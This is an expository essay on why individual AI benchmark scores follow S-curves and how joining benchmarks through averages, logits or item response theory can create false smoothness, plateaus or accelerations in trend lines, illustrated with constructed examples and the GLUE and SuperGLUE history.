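# How the S-curves of individual benchmarks shape long-run trend lines of AI progress

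## Why benchmark scores follow S-curves and how they are joined into one line

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run successive AI systems on the same set, and plotting their scores against their release dates is one of the most common ways to show AI progress. Scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and then crowd together near the top, at which point researchers move to a harder test. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months of release. Anyone who wants a longer trend line has to join many short curves, and its shape then depends on how they are joined as well as on the systems tested.

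The short curves of individual benchmarks usually look like a stretched S, or sigmoid. They rise slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

### Where the S comes from

In a simplified model of a 100-question test, a system answers a question correctly if its ability exceeds the question's difficulty and fails otherwise. Its score is then the share of questions whose difficulty is below its ability. If most difficulties cluster around a middle value, a system that improves at a steady pace gains few correct answers at first, then many, then few again.

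As a hypothetical example, suppose the difficulties of a benchmark's questions follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 on some scale of ability. A system at 30 scores about 2%, and systems at 40, 50, 60 and 70 score 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Equal steps in ability therefore bring gains of 14, 34, 34 and 14 percentage points. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 makes the curve half as steep in the middle and spreads it over twice the range of ability, so the same five systems score 16%, 31%, 50%, 69% and 84%.

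A system whose ability is close to a question's difficulty gets it right some of the time, so real questions don't have sharp thresholds. This flattens the test's curve further but leaves it an S. If each question has a normal-shaped curve with spread r, and the difficulties have spread s, the curve for the whole test has spread √(r² + s²).

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the technical description of an index that puts many benchmarks on one scale, gives a real example of this difference. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) have the same difficulty on the index, but a model's expected score takes about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Steady improvement in the models would therefore look almost three times as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

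### The general curve

Two more numbers complete the description, because scores rarely run from exactly 0% to exactly 100%:

score = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale, and a is the slope parameter. The floor c is the score of a system with none of the tested ability, such as 25% for guessing among four options. The ceiling d is the highest score anyone can reach. When θ equals D, the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, so a test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95% has its midpoint at 60%. The curve's steepness at that midpoint is a(d − c)/4.

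The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that models the chance of a correct answer as a function of the test-taker's ability and of properties of the question. It estimates abilities and question properties together from the record of who answered what, so people who sat different exams can be compared. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applied it to AI, with video games as the questions and game-playing programs as the test-takers. Perception researchers use the same four numbers under other names. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, for instance, calls the floor the "guess rate" and the gap between the ceiling and 100% the "lapse rate".

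In human testing, a ceiling below 100% reflects slips by able people. For AI benchmarks, errors in the answer key are a bigger worry. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the four-parameter curve to individual questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Most correctly keyed questions had a ceiling near 100%. Questions with a wrong key formed a separate group with ceilings close to the floor, because stronger models did not converge on the listed answer. Land and Bikel then ranked the questions by how much better a curve with a ceiling of zero fitted than one with a ceiling of 100%. A language model, weighing the judgements of several others, found wrong keys in 95% of the 200 most suspect questions, so the 95% measures agreement between two automated methods. The results still show that wrong keys lower ceilings. A whole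 test's ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings, so if one key in twenty is wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%.

### From scores back to ability

To read ability off a score, one runs the curve backwards. For a test with floor 0 and ceiling 1, the inverse of σ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The logit turns a logistic S-curve into a straight line. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, from 80% to 90% a step of 0.81, and from 99% to 99.9% a step of 2.3. The probit straightens an S-curve shaped like the normal distribution's cumulative curve, such as the one in the invented example above. Multiplying probit values by 1.7 converts them approximately to the logit scale (Pavlech and Martinková, 2024, *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*). After that conversion, the two scales barely differ in the middle. They differ more at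 the ends because the normal curve has thinner tails, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is 1.3 on the converted probit scale, compared with 2.3 on the logit scale.

The assumed curve between ability and expected score is called the link function. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the size of the gaps between models comes from the link function and not from the scores themselves. Sometimes data can settle which link is right. Chess ratings moved from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve allowed. AI benchmark data are too noisy at the ends of the score range to settle the choice. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight ramp cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit barely changed (R² of 0.864 for the S-curve, 0.868 for the ramp). Yet the step from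 80% to 90% is as large as the step from 50% to 60% on the ramp, and twice as large on the S-curve's logit scale. Lewis thinks the choice matters little for the overall trend and more for the distance between two particular models. That seems right as long as most scores come from the middle of the curve.

Floors and ceilings need handling before any of this. The usual correction first rescales the score to (p − c)/(d − c), so that the floor becomes 0 and the ceiling 1, and then takes the logit. The two steps collapse into one expression, the corrected logit:

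ln((p − c)/(d − p))

The correction can make a large difference. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 40% is a step of 0.44 in the plain logit and 1.25 in the corrected one, because 30% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Correcting for a ceiling has a similar effect on scores near the top. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists an error rate of 43% for the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, which puts the ceiling at 57%. A raw score of 50% on that test becomes 88% after correction, which raises its logit from 0 to almost 2.

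The floor correction assumes that a system either knows the answer or guesses blindly. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of mouse vision, applies the same correction and calls this assumption high-threshold theory. The assumption doesn't always hold for language models. Land and Bikel point out that a tempting wrong option can pull weak models below the chance rate, and a score below the assumed floor has no corrected logit. A perfect score doesn't have one either. Epoch AI avoids this problem by moving all scores into the range from 0.1% to 99.9% before fitting. This is reasonable, but the most extreme scores then partly depend on the limits chosen.

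### Why the ends carry little information

A score on n questions is a sample. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends. That makes scores near 100% look precise. But the S-curve is flat there, and converting back to ability means dividing by its slope. The logit changes by 1/(p(1 − p)) for each unit of score, so its standard error is approximately

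1/√(n·p(1 − p))

For a test with 200 questions, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%:

| Score | Standard error of the score | Logit | Standard error of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 4.60 | 0.71 |

At 99% the system has missed two questions. One more miss would lower its logit by 0.4, and one fewer would raise it by 0.7. (The approximation itself is getting rough by this point, since the error is no longer symmetric.)

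Guessing makes low scores even less precise than the table suggests. For a score of 30% on a four-option test with 200 questions, the logit has a standard error of 0.15 before correcting for guessing and 0.69 after. Guessing alone would score about 25%, and the small remainder is hard to measure.

In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Ihle and Bynke treat a benchmark as an instrument that is sensitive only within a range of ability centred on its own difficulty. Their toy model estimates the uncertainty in a model's ability by dividing the typical scatter of scores around the benchmark's fitted S-curve by the curve's slope at each point. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% locates a model on Epoch's index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points. This fivefold loss of precision is probably overstated, because the toy model assumes the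 same scatter everywhere, and Ihle and Bynke concede that scatter tends to be smaller near the ends of the curve. With sampling error alone, the table gives a loss of a little over twofold between the same two scores.

Test designers also face a trade-off between range and precision. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of about the same difficulty separates models finely within a narrow band of ability and hardly at all outside it. Spreading out the difficulties widens the band but leaves fewer questions in each part of it, which makes the scores noisier. Adding questions improves precision throughout the band but makes the benchmark more expensive.

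Saturation is the point at which this loss of precision hides the differences between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to permit. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which better models may still end. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation. The exact share is uncertain because they deliberately inflate the sampling error by treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n. When they used the full n, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than one in five kept the same grade on their five-grade saturation scale.

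### Three ways of joining tests

Each test is informative only over a limited range, so a long trend needs several joined into a stitched series. The stretch where the series moves from one test to the next is a changeover.

The simplest method is to plot each test's scores over time, usually on one chart. This adds no distortion beyond that of the S-curves themselves, but the tests have no common scale, so a model that scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one appears at two heights. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2026) criticises the habit of looking for speed-ups in such charts. An apparent speed-up may be the lower bend of an S-curve. If scores go from 10% to 11%, 13% and then 20%, the score has accelerated, but ability may not have.

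A second method averages the percentages, which gives one number per model and is easy to explain. As Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo note, it assumes that results on different tests are commensurate, so that a point on one is worth a point on another. The differing slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI show that this assumption can fail badly. The average also changes when the set of tests changes. A model that scores 90% and 80% on two tests averages 85%, but if someone adds a harder test on which it scores 10%, its average drops to 60% even though the model hasn't changed. Saturated tests stay in the average as near-constants and dilute the differences measured by the remaining tests.

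The third method estimates a single latent (unobserved) ability for each model by fitting all the benchmark results at once. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using the S-curve above with its floor fixed at 0% and its ceiling at 100%. The method is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses it, and METR's time horizon uses a similar method that takes the time people need for a task as a proxy for its difficulty.

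Models that took more than one test make it possible to put the tests on a common scale. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and two models have taken both it and a new test. Model X scores 73% on the old test and 12% on the new one, which is 1 and −2 in logits. Model Y scores 88% and 50%, which is 2 and 0. On the old test's scale, X has ability 1 and Y has ability 2. One unit of ability made a difference of two logits on the new test, so the new test has slope 2, and since Y scored 50% there, its difficulty is 2. If a later model Z takes only the new test and scores 88%, it has ability 3 on the old test's scale, even though it never took the old test.

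The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Two other assumptions matter much more. The first is that a single number can sum up a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say plainly that this is false and assume it for simplicity. The second is that every test follows the same S-curve once shifted and stretched. Lewis calls this dubious, and without it the fit would only rank the models.

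Even if both assumptions hold, noise in the scores can distort the trend at the changeover between tests. Suppose Y scores 85% on the old test instead of 88%, a difference well within the sampling error of a 200-question test. Y's ability falls to 1.73, the new test's estimated slope rises from 2 to 2.7, and Z's lead over Y shrinks from 1 to 0.73. A three-point change on a test that Z never took has therefore reduced the latest step in the trend by about a quarter. A real fit averages out some of this noise because it uses many models that took both tests. At a changeover, though, those models tend to score high on the old test and low on the new one, where scores are least informative. Ho and colleagues suspect that this problem affects their own estimates for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks yet, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve,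 and the fit probably overestimates how hard the tests are.

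## A constructed example: how a known rate of progress can be misread

With real benchmarks nobody knows how fast ability has actually grown, so it is hard to tell whether a bend in a trend line comes from the models or from the tests. An invented world removes that difficulty, because its maker sets the answer in advance. (Ho and colleagues try out their own method on synthetic data for the same reason.)

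In this example, one new model appears each year, starting in year 0, and its ability equals the number of the year, so progress is exactly one unit a year. Scores on every test follow a logistic S-curve without noise. Unless stated otherwise, the curve has a slope of 1, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Because progress is constant, any bend in a trend line must come from the tests or from how an analyst reads them.

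### False smoothness and false plateaus

Suppose there are three tests, with difficulties of 2, 6 and 10. The table gives each model's scores, its average over all three tests, and its average if nobody builds the middle test.

| Year | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 6 | Difficulty 10 | Average of three | Average without the middle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
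| 4 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 67% | 56% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% | 75% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 94% |

Scores on each test follow a pronounced S-curve. The score on the middle test rises by 3 points between years 2 and 3 and by 23 points between years 5 and 6. Yet from year 1 to year 11, the average of the three scores rises by between 7 and 9 points every year and stays within a point of a straight line.

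The average rises in a straight line because of how the tests are spaced. Each test contributes 100 points over its life, and a new one enters its steep part every four years, so the average gains about 33 points every four years, or 8 a year. If the difficulties were 2, 8 and 14 instead, the average would rise unevenly, by 8 points a year on the steep parts and 3 in between.

False smoothness is when a trend line is nearly straight because of how the tests are placed. Here the line is right, because ability does grow steadily, but it can stay fairly straight even when ability doesn't. Suppose the rate of progress halves after year 6, and the test-makers, seeing models bunch together, make the third test easier and steeper, with a difficulty of 8 and a slope of 2. The average of the three tests then rises from 50% in year 6 to 88% in year 11, or 7.7 points a year, compared with 8.2 if progress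 had never slowed. Growth in the average dips just after year 6, but by year 10 it is almost 10 points a year, faster than at any time before the slowdown.

The test-makers' behaviour in this example is plausible. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests that when existing benchmarks can't separate similar models, pressure grows to find ones that can, so a large pool of benchmarks may contain too many tasks around the levels where models cluster.

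The opposite error is a false plateau, a flat stretch caused by a gap in difficulty between tests. The last column of the table, which leaves out the middle test, shows one. The average gains 38 points in the first four years, 12 in the next four and 38 in the last four. One unit of ability adds 12 points around an ability of 2, where the average rises fastest, but only 2 points around an ability of 6. An analyst might well announce in year 8 that progress had stalled, and in year 10 that it had recovered.

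When converted to logits, the scores on the two remaining tests both keep rising by one unit a year throughout the plateau, so in principle the rate of progress can still be recovered. In practice, the scores are too close to the ends of the scale to show it. In year 8, the model misses one question in 400 on the easy test, which is half a question on average on a 200-question test.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) examines benchmarks with the test information function, which can also measure this loss. The function sums each question's contribution to the precision of an ability estimate at a given level. A question contributes most when its slope is high and its difficulty is close to that level. For a test with n questions of equal difficulty and slope a, the sum is n·a²·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The standard error of ability is one divided by the square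 root of the total across tests. With 200 questions per test, the standard error for the year-6 model is 0.13 units with all three tests and 0.38 without the middle one. Without the middle test, the difference between two successive models has a standard error of about half a year's progress.

Real benchmarks can be narrow enough for such gaps. Question difficulties on the ability scale used in *Item Response Scaling Laws* have a standard deviation of 0.29 for HellaSwag (choosing the ending of a sentence) and 0.19 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

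### Spurious acceleration and hidden slowdown

Averages are a crude way to join tests, so suppose a more careful analyst converts every score to a logit and estimates ability from it. Up to year 5, the analyst uses the test with difficulty 2 and gets every ability right. The analyst then switches to a new test with difficulty 6 and slope 2, but assumes its slope is 1, as on the old test.

The analyst uses the year-5 model, which has taken both tests, to put them on the same scale. The model scores 12% on the new test, a logit of −2. Its ability is 5, so the analyst concludes that the new test has a difficulty of 7. The series now continues from year 5 without a break in level. The table shows how it continues if the rate of progress stays the same, and if it halves at the changeover.

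| Year | True ability, steady progress | Score | Ability as read | True ability, halved progress | Score | Ability as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 5 | 5 | 12% | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 7 | 5.5 | 27% | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 88% | 9 | 6 | 50% | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 98% | 11 | 6.5 | 73% | 8 |

Steady progress appears to double. This is a spurious acceleration, a rise in the measured rate that comes from the test. Progress that has really halved appears to continue at one unit a year, which makes it a hidden slowdown. Both follow from one rule:

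apparent growth = true growth × (true slope ÷ assumed slope)

A new test half as steep as assumed does the reverse, making steady progress seem to halve and hiding a real doubling.

A twofold difference in steepness is realistic, since ARC-AGI is almost three times as steep as WeirdML on Epoch's index.

If the analyst had misread every slope by the same factor, only the scale's arbitrary unit would have changed. But if the error differs between tests, the trend bends where one test replaces another. New tests often arrive at the same time as a new kind of model, so the new models will usually seem a plausible explanation for the bend.

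### Floors and ceilings left uncorrected

A single test can also bend a straight line. Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25% and the analyst takes the plain logit of the raw score. If x is the true logit, a(θ − D), and c the floor, the analyst gets

ln(c + eˣ) − ln(1 − c)

With a ceiling d below 100% and no guessing, the plain logit is

x + ln d − ln(1 + (1 − d)eˣ)

The next table shows how one-unit steps change the score on a test with a 25% floor and on one with a 90% ceiling.

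| True step in x | As read with an uncorrected 25% floor | As read with an uncorrected 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The floor makes steady progress look like a doubling over four years, while the ceiling makes it look like a slowdown by more than half. The next step, from 3 to 4, would appear as only 0.24.

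Estimating the slope from the data, as most latent-ability methods do, only partly corrects this. The first four steps in the floor column average 0.75, so a fit would give a slope of about 0.75. Dividing the steps by that slope gives 0.63, 0.94, 1.16 and 1.27. Their average is now right, but the last is still twice the first. The fit by Ho and colleagues has this weakness because it corrects for neither floors nor ceilings.

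Correcting for a ceiling that doesn't exist can be worse than making no correction. If the true ceiling is 100% and the analyst assumes 90%, a rise in logit from 1 to 2 appears as a gain of 2.4 instead of 1. A year later the model scores 95%, which is above the assumed ceiling, so its corrected logit is undefined.

### The choice of curve

Even with the right slope, floor and ceiling, the analyst has to choose a link function. Suppose a test yields scores of 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% in four successive years. In this world, a test with a slope of 2.3 gives almost exactly that series. The table converts the three yearly gains with the logit, the probit and the cauchit. The cauchit is the inverse of the cumulative curve of the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very thick tails.

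| Rise in score | Logit step | Probit step | Cauchit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 3.08 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.40 | 1.04 | 28.7 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.76 | 286 |

Progress is nearly steady when measured in logits, slows by 40% in probits, and grows almost tenfold a year in cauchits. The cauchit is an extreme choice, but the four scores don't rule it out. The logit is correct here only because this example was built with logistic curves.

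Multiplying probits by a constant doesn't remove the difference, because the ratio of logit to probit grows as scores rise above 50%. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, calculated that the ratio is about 1.6 near 50%, 1.65 at 80%, 1.70 at 88% and 1.80 at 96%. It reaches 2.0 at 99% and 2.2 at 99.9%.

Statisticians often treat the two curves as interchangeable, and for many purposes they are. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015) proves that logit and probit classifiers give the same yes-or-no predictions in the setting it studies. This equivalence may not extend to trend lines, because they depend on distances and yes-or-no predictions depend only on which side of 50% a case falls. The paper also quotes the mathematician William Feller, who complained that people had announced a logistic "law"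 of growth for everything from bacteria to railways when normal and Cauchy curves fitted the same data just as well.

Better data would only help a little to distinguish a logistic curve from a cumulative normal curve, because the two never differ by as much as one percentage point after rescaling by 1.7. A test needs about 8,400 questions to measure a score near 70% with a standard error of half a point.

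### Checks that would expose each error

Analysts often defend a capability scale by showing that it ranks models sensibly, or that the ranking stays the same when the method changes. This check can't detect any of the misreadings above, because they all keep the models in the correct order. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) recounts the psychologist S. S. Stevens's distinction between ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale remains valid under any transformation that preserves order. Measuring a rate of progress requires an interval scale, which remains valid only under changes to its zero point and unit.

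*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a real example of how an estimated rate of progress can change even when the ranking of models barely does. Zhu fitted a latent ability to 782 models and used it to estimate how fast the price of AI fell at constant quality. Ten older benchmarks anchored the comparison between earlier and later models. Zhu then removed six of them because they behaved differently for models from different years, which may mean that their questions had leaked into training data. The ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but when Zhu took the ability estimates at face value, the estimated annual fall in log price shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. Under the more cautious method that Zhu had chosen in advance, it shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, a change small enough to be noise.

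The analyst who misread the slope had aligned the two tests using a single model. Adding a second shared model, from year 6, reveals the mistake, because that model is one logit above the year-5 model on the old test but two logits above it on the new one.

With 200 questions, though, the one-logit gap on the old test has a standard error of 0.63, because both models score above 95%. A bridging test of the same length with a difficulty of 4, on which they score 73% and 88%, would reduce the error to 0.27. Such a test is worth keeping in use after public attention has moved to a harder one.

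School testing has long faced this problem, because measuring growth requires tests for successive grades to share a scale. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* (Briggs) simulated four successive grades, each taking a 20-question test that shared 10 questions with the test for each neighbouring grade. True growth between grades was 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimates were 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. This suggests that overlapping tests can recover growth well, but the simulation generated its answers with the same curve that it then fitted, and all its questions had the same slope.

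In studies of real pupils, measured growth depends on how the tests are linked. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, linked mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 in several ways. Growth looked much larger when the shared questions came from the higher of the two grades being linked than when they came from the lower. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests and found that the pattern of growth depended on how far each scale had been stretched or compressed, although growth slowed with age on all eight. For AI, the equivalent check is to repeat the linking with different sets of shared tests, some easy and some hard, and see whether the bend remains.

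A change in the spread between existing models is another warning sign. When the analyst reads a slope of 2 as 1, the measured yearly growth doubles, and so does the measured distance between any two unchanged models. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, describe a related pattern in school tests, "scale shrinkage", in which pupils' scores vary less in higher grades than in lower ones. A sudden change in spread at a changeover could also mean that models really have become more or less alike. The analyst can tell whether the slope is wrong by testing the same two models on both sides of the changeover.

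A plot of test information along the ability scale, with the models marked on it, would help detect false smoothness and false plateaus. The gap at 6 would be obvious. Removing one test at a time and redrawing the average would also show how much the average's shape depends on each test.

Timing also helps distinguish a gap between tests from a real slowdown. Suppose a second developer follows the same path two years behind the leader. A gap between tests sits at a fixed level of ability, so the leader's average stalls in years 4 to 8 and the follower's in years 6 to 10. If a shortage of chips had slowed everyone down in year 4, both averages would have stalled at the same time. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a real change can also spread from one developer to another with a delay.

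The simplest check for a floor is to run a program that guesses at random, and for a ceiling, to audit the questions that the best models miss. If neither is possible, one can plot the suspect test's plain logits against those of another test on which the same models score in the middle range. The points lie on a straight line unless an uncorrected floor flattens it at the bottom or an uncorrected ceiling flattens it at the top.

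To see how much the link function matters, the analyst can refit the trend with probits and then with only the scores between 20% and 80%. Within that range, Linacre's ratio of logits to probits stays between 1.6 and 1.65, so the two scales agree on relative distances to within a few per cent. Limiting the series of 50%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% to that range would leave only the first score, so the analyst could no longer tell whether progress was steady or slowing.

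## From GLUE to harder language tests: curves plotted against a human baseline

Benchmarks lack a common scale, but one way to compare them is to measure each against human performance. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plots the history of popular benchmarks on one chart, with each benchmark's starting score set at −1 and human performance at 0. Older tests took decades to reach human performance, while newer ones took only a few years. In *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post on Contextual AI's blog, Kiela and three co-authors added newer tests and noted that others had used the first chart to demonstrate accelerating progress.

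Our World in Data still has a version of the chart online, titled *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. It sets the start at −100, and its data end in 2023. The reasoning behind the chart is still common, but the chart's two best-known language tests show how that reasoning can go wrong.

Each point on the chart is

position = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

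where the starting score is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This shifts and stretches each curve vertically but leaves its S-shape alone. It also doesn't put the tests on a common scale of ability, because the distance from −1 to 0 can stand for a large improvement on one test and a small one on another.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE on the chart

GLUE is a set of nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark in April 2018 and reported an average of 70.0 for its best baseline. In May 2019, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder successor with eight tasks and reported a best baseline of 71.5 and a human score of 89.8. The table applies the formula to the main results.

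| Test | Date | System | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | Best baseline | 70.0 | −1.00 |
| GLUE | 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | −0.84 |
| GLUE | 2018 | BERT | 80.2 | −0.40 |
| GLUE | 24 May 2019 | Best system | 83.9 | −0.19 |
| GLUE | Early July 2019 | Best system | 88.4 | +0.08 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Best baseline | 71.5 | −1.00 |
| SuperGLUE | Summer 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 | −0.28 |
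| SuperGLUE | October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | −0.05 |
| SuperGLUE | 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa | 89.9 | +0.01 |

According to *Plotting Progress in AI*, GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster. By these dates, however, GLUE took 13 to 15 months to cross the human baseline and SuperGLUE took about 20. SuperGLUE scores did rise faster for most of the climb. They had covered 95% of the distance to the baseline after five months, when *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported T5's score, while GLUE scores had covered only 81% after 13 months. The last 0.9 points on SuperGLUE then took 14 months.

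The human baseline is a rough estimate. GLUE had no overall human score for its first year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, supplied one by giving crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then taking the majority answer of five workers. A model passed their score of 87.1 only weeks after it was published. They call the score a conservative estimate. On one paraphrase task the best models beat the workers by more than 12 points, but those models had trained on 364,000 examples. On the questions where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a gap of 10 points, compared with 7 on the full test.

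Averaging also helped models pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE. In *DeBERTa* (2020), the strongest version of the model, an ensemble, averaged 90.3 but beat people on only three of the eight tasks. Large leads in reading comprehension made up for deficits elsewhere. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the ranking with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and put people back in front by 88.7 to 87.6. However, the human score is 88.7 only if the mean includes two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. On the eight official tasks, a geometric mean still favours DeBERTa, by 89.9 to 89.1, so the choice of tasks affected the ranking more than the choice of mean did.

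### Why steeper lines need not mean faster progress

Every line on the chart climbs from −1 to 0, so its average steepness is one divided by the time it takes to get there. If ability grows at a steady rate r, this is

average steepness = r / (human ability − ability at the start)

A line can be steep because r is high or because models were already close to human level when the test was released. Suppose model ability starts at zero and grows by one unit a year, and human ability is 12. Models then take 12, 6 and 3 years to reach human level on tests released in years 0, 6 and 9. All three lines cross the human baseline in the same year, but the last is four times as steep as the first, even though the rate of progress never changed. Human ability hardly changes while models improve, so models tend to start closer to human level on later tests of the same skill. The effect is less regular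 in real tests because they measure different skills, from handwriting to reasoning. r may well have risen too, and the chart can't separate the two causes.

The starting score also distorts the curve, because it is the best baseline in one paper and not necessarily the best system available. Wang and colleagues also listed better results from elsewhere on five of SuperGLUE's tasks. Substituting those would raise the starting score from 71.5 to about 73.8, so roughly an eighth of the climb had already happened by release.

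Test-makers also choose tasks that are hard for current models. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues collected about 30 proposals, tested a BERT-based model and people on the suitable ones, and dropped tasks that were too easy for the model or too hard for untrained people. This is sensible test design, but the selection can reflect quirks of the model used for filtering. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, their best BERT baseline scored 64.3%, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer. RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, scored 89.0%. That task, with 146 test questions, accounts for almost a quarter of RoBERTa's 13-point jump in the average.

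The spread of question difficulties determines how gains on a test are distributed over time. Suppose two tests have an average difficulty of 2 and a human baseline at ability 4, with no floor or ceiling to correct for. If models start at ability 0 and gain one unit a year, they reach the baseline in four years on both tests. With a slope of 1, the steepest year covers 30% of the distance from the starting score to the human score. With a slope of 3, which reflects more tightly clustered difficulties, it covers 45%, and the final year covers only 5%. Someone who looked only at the middle of the two curves would think progress was 50% faster on the second test.

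How people run the test also matters. Early systems were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained on each task's examples before the test. GPT-3, released after T5, was given only 32 examples in its prompt and scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, according to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021). That score is −0.98 on the chart, almost back at the start. The 2023 update suggests that the move to this kind of few-shot testing made later lines slightly less steep.

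### How tests saturate

A test can still be useful after models pass the human baseline, because those models may differ from one another. Akhtar and colleagues therefore ignore human scores in their study of 60 language benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. On a test of n questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

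with √n in place of the usual n. They divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by this error to get R, and treat the models as indistinguishable if R is at most 1.96. A graded index, exp(−R²), runs from near 0 for well-separated models to 1 for identical scores. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which requires the gap to be smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Fourteen of those reached 0.9.

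On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the index depends heavily on using √n instead of n. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92, graded "very high". With the full n, R would be 1.4 and the index 0.14, graded "low", though most readers would call the test exhausted either way.

A more serious problem with reading the 29 as exhausted tests is how the ceiling is measured. Saturation is also supposed to require scores near the ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best observed score for the ceiling, so the best model always meets this requirement. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets a saturation index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks more like stagnation, and their conference slides cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a case where stagnation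 ended. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) had already described benchmarks on which a burst of progress followed a long flat stretch. An analyst who drops a test as soon as the top models' scores bunch together could miss such a burst.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though that difference is not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests scored lower on the index, partly because a larger n shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

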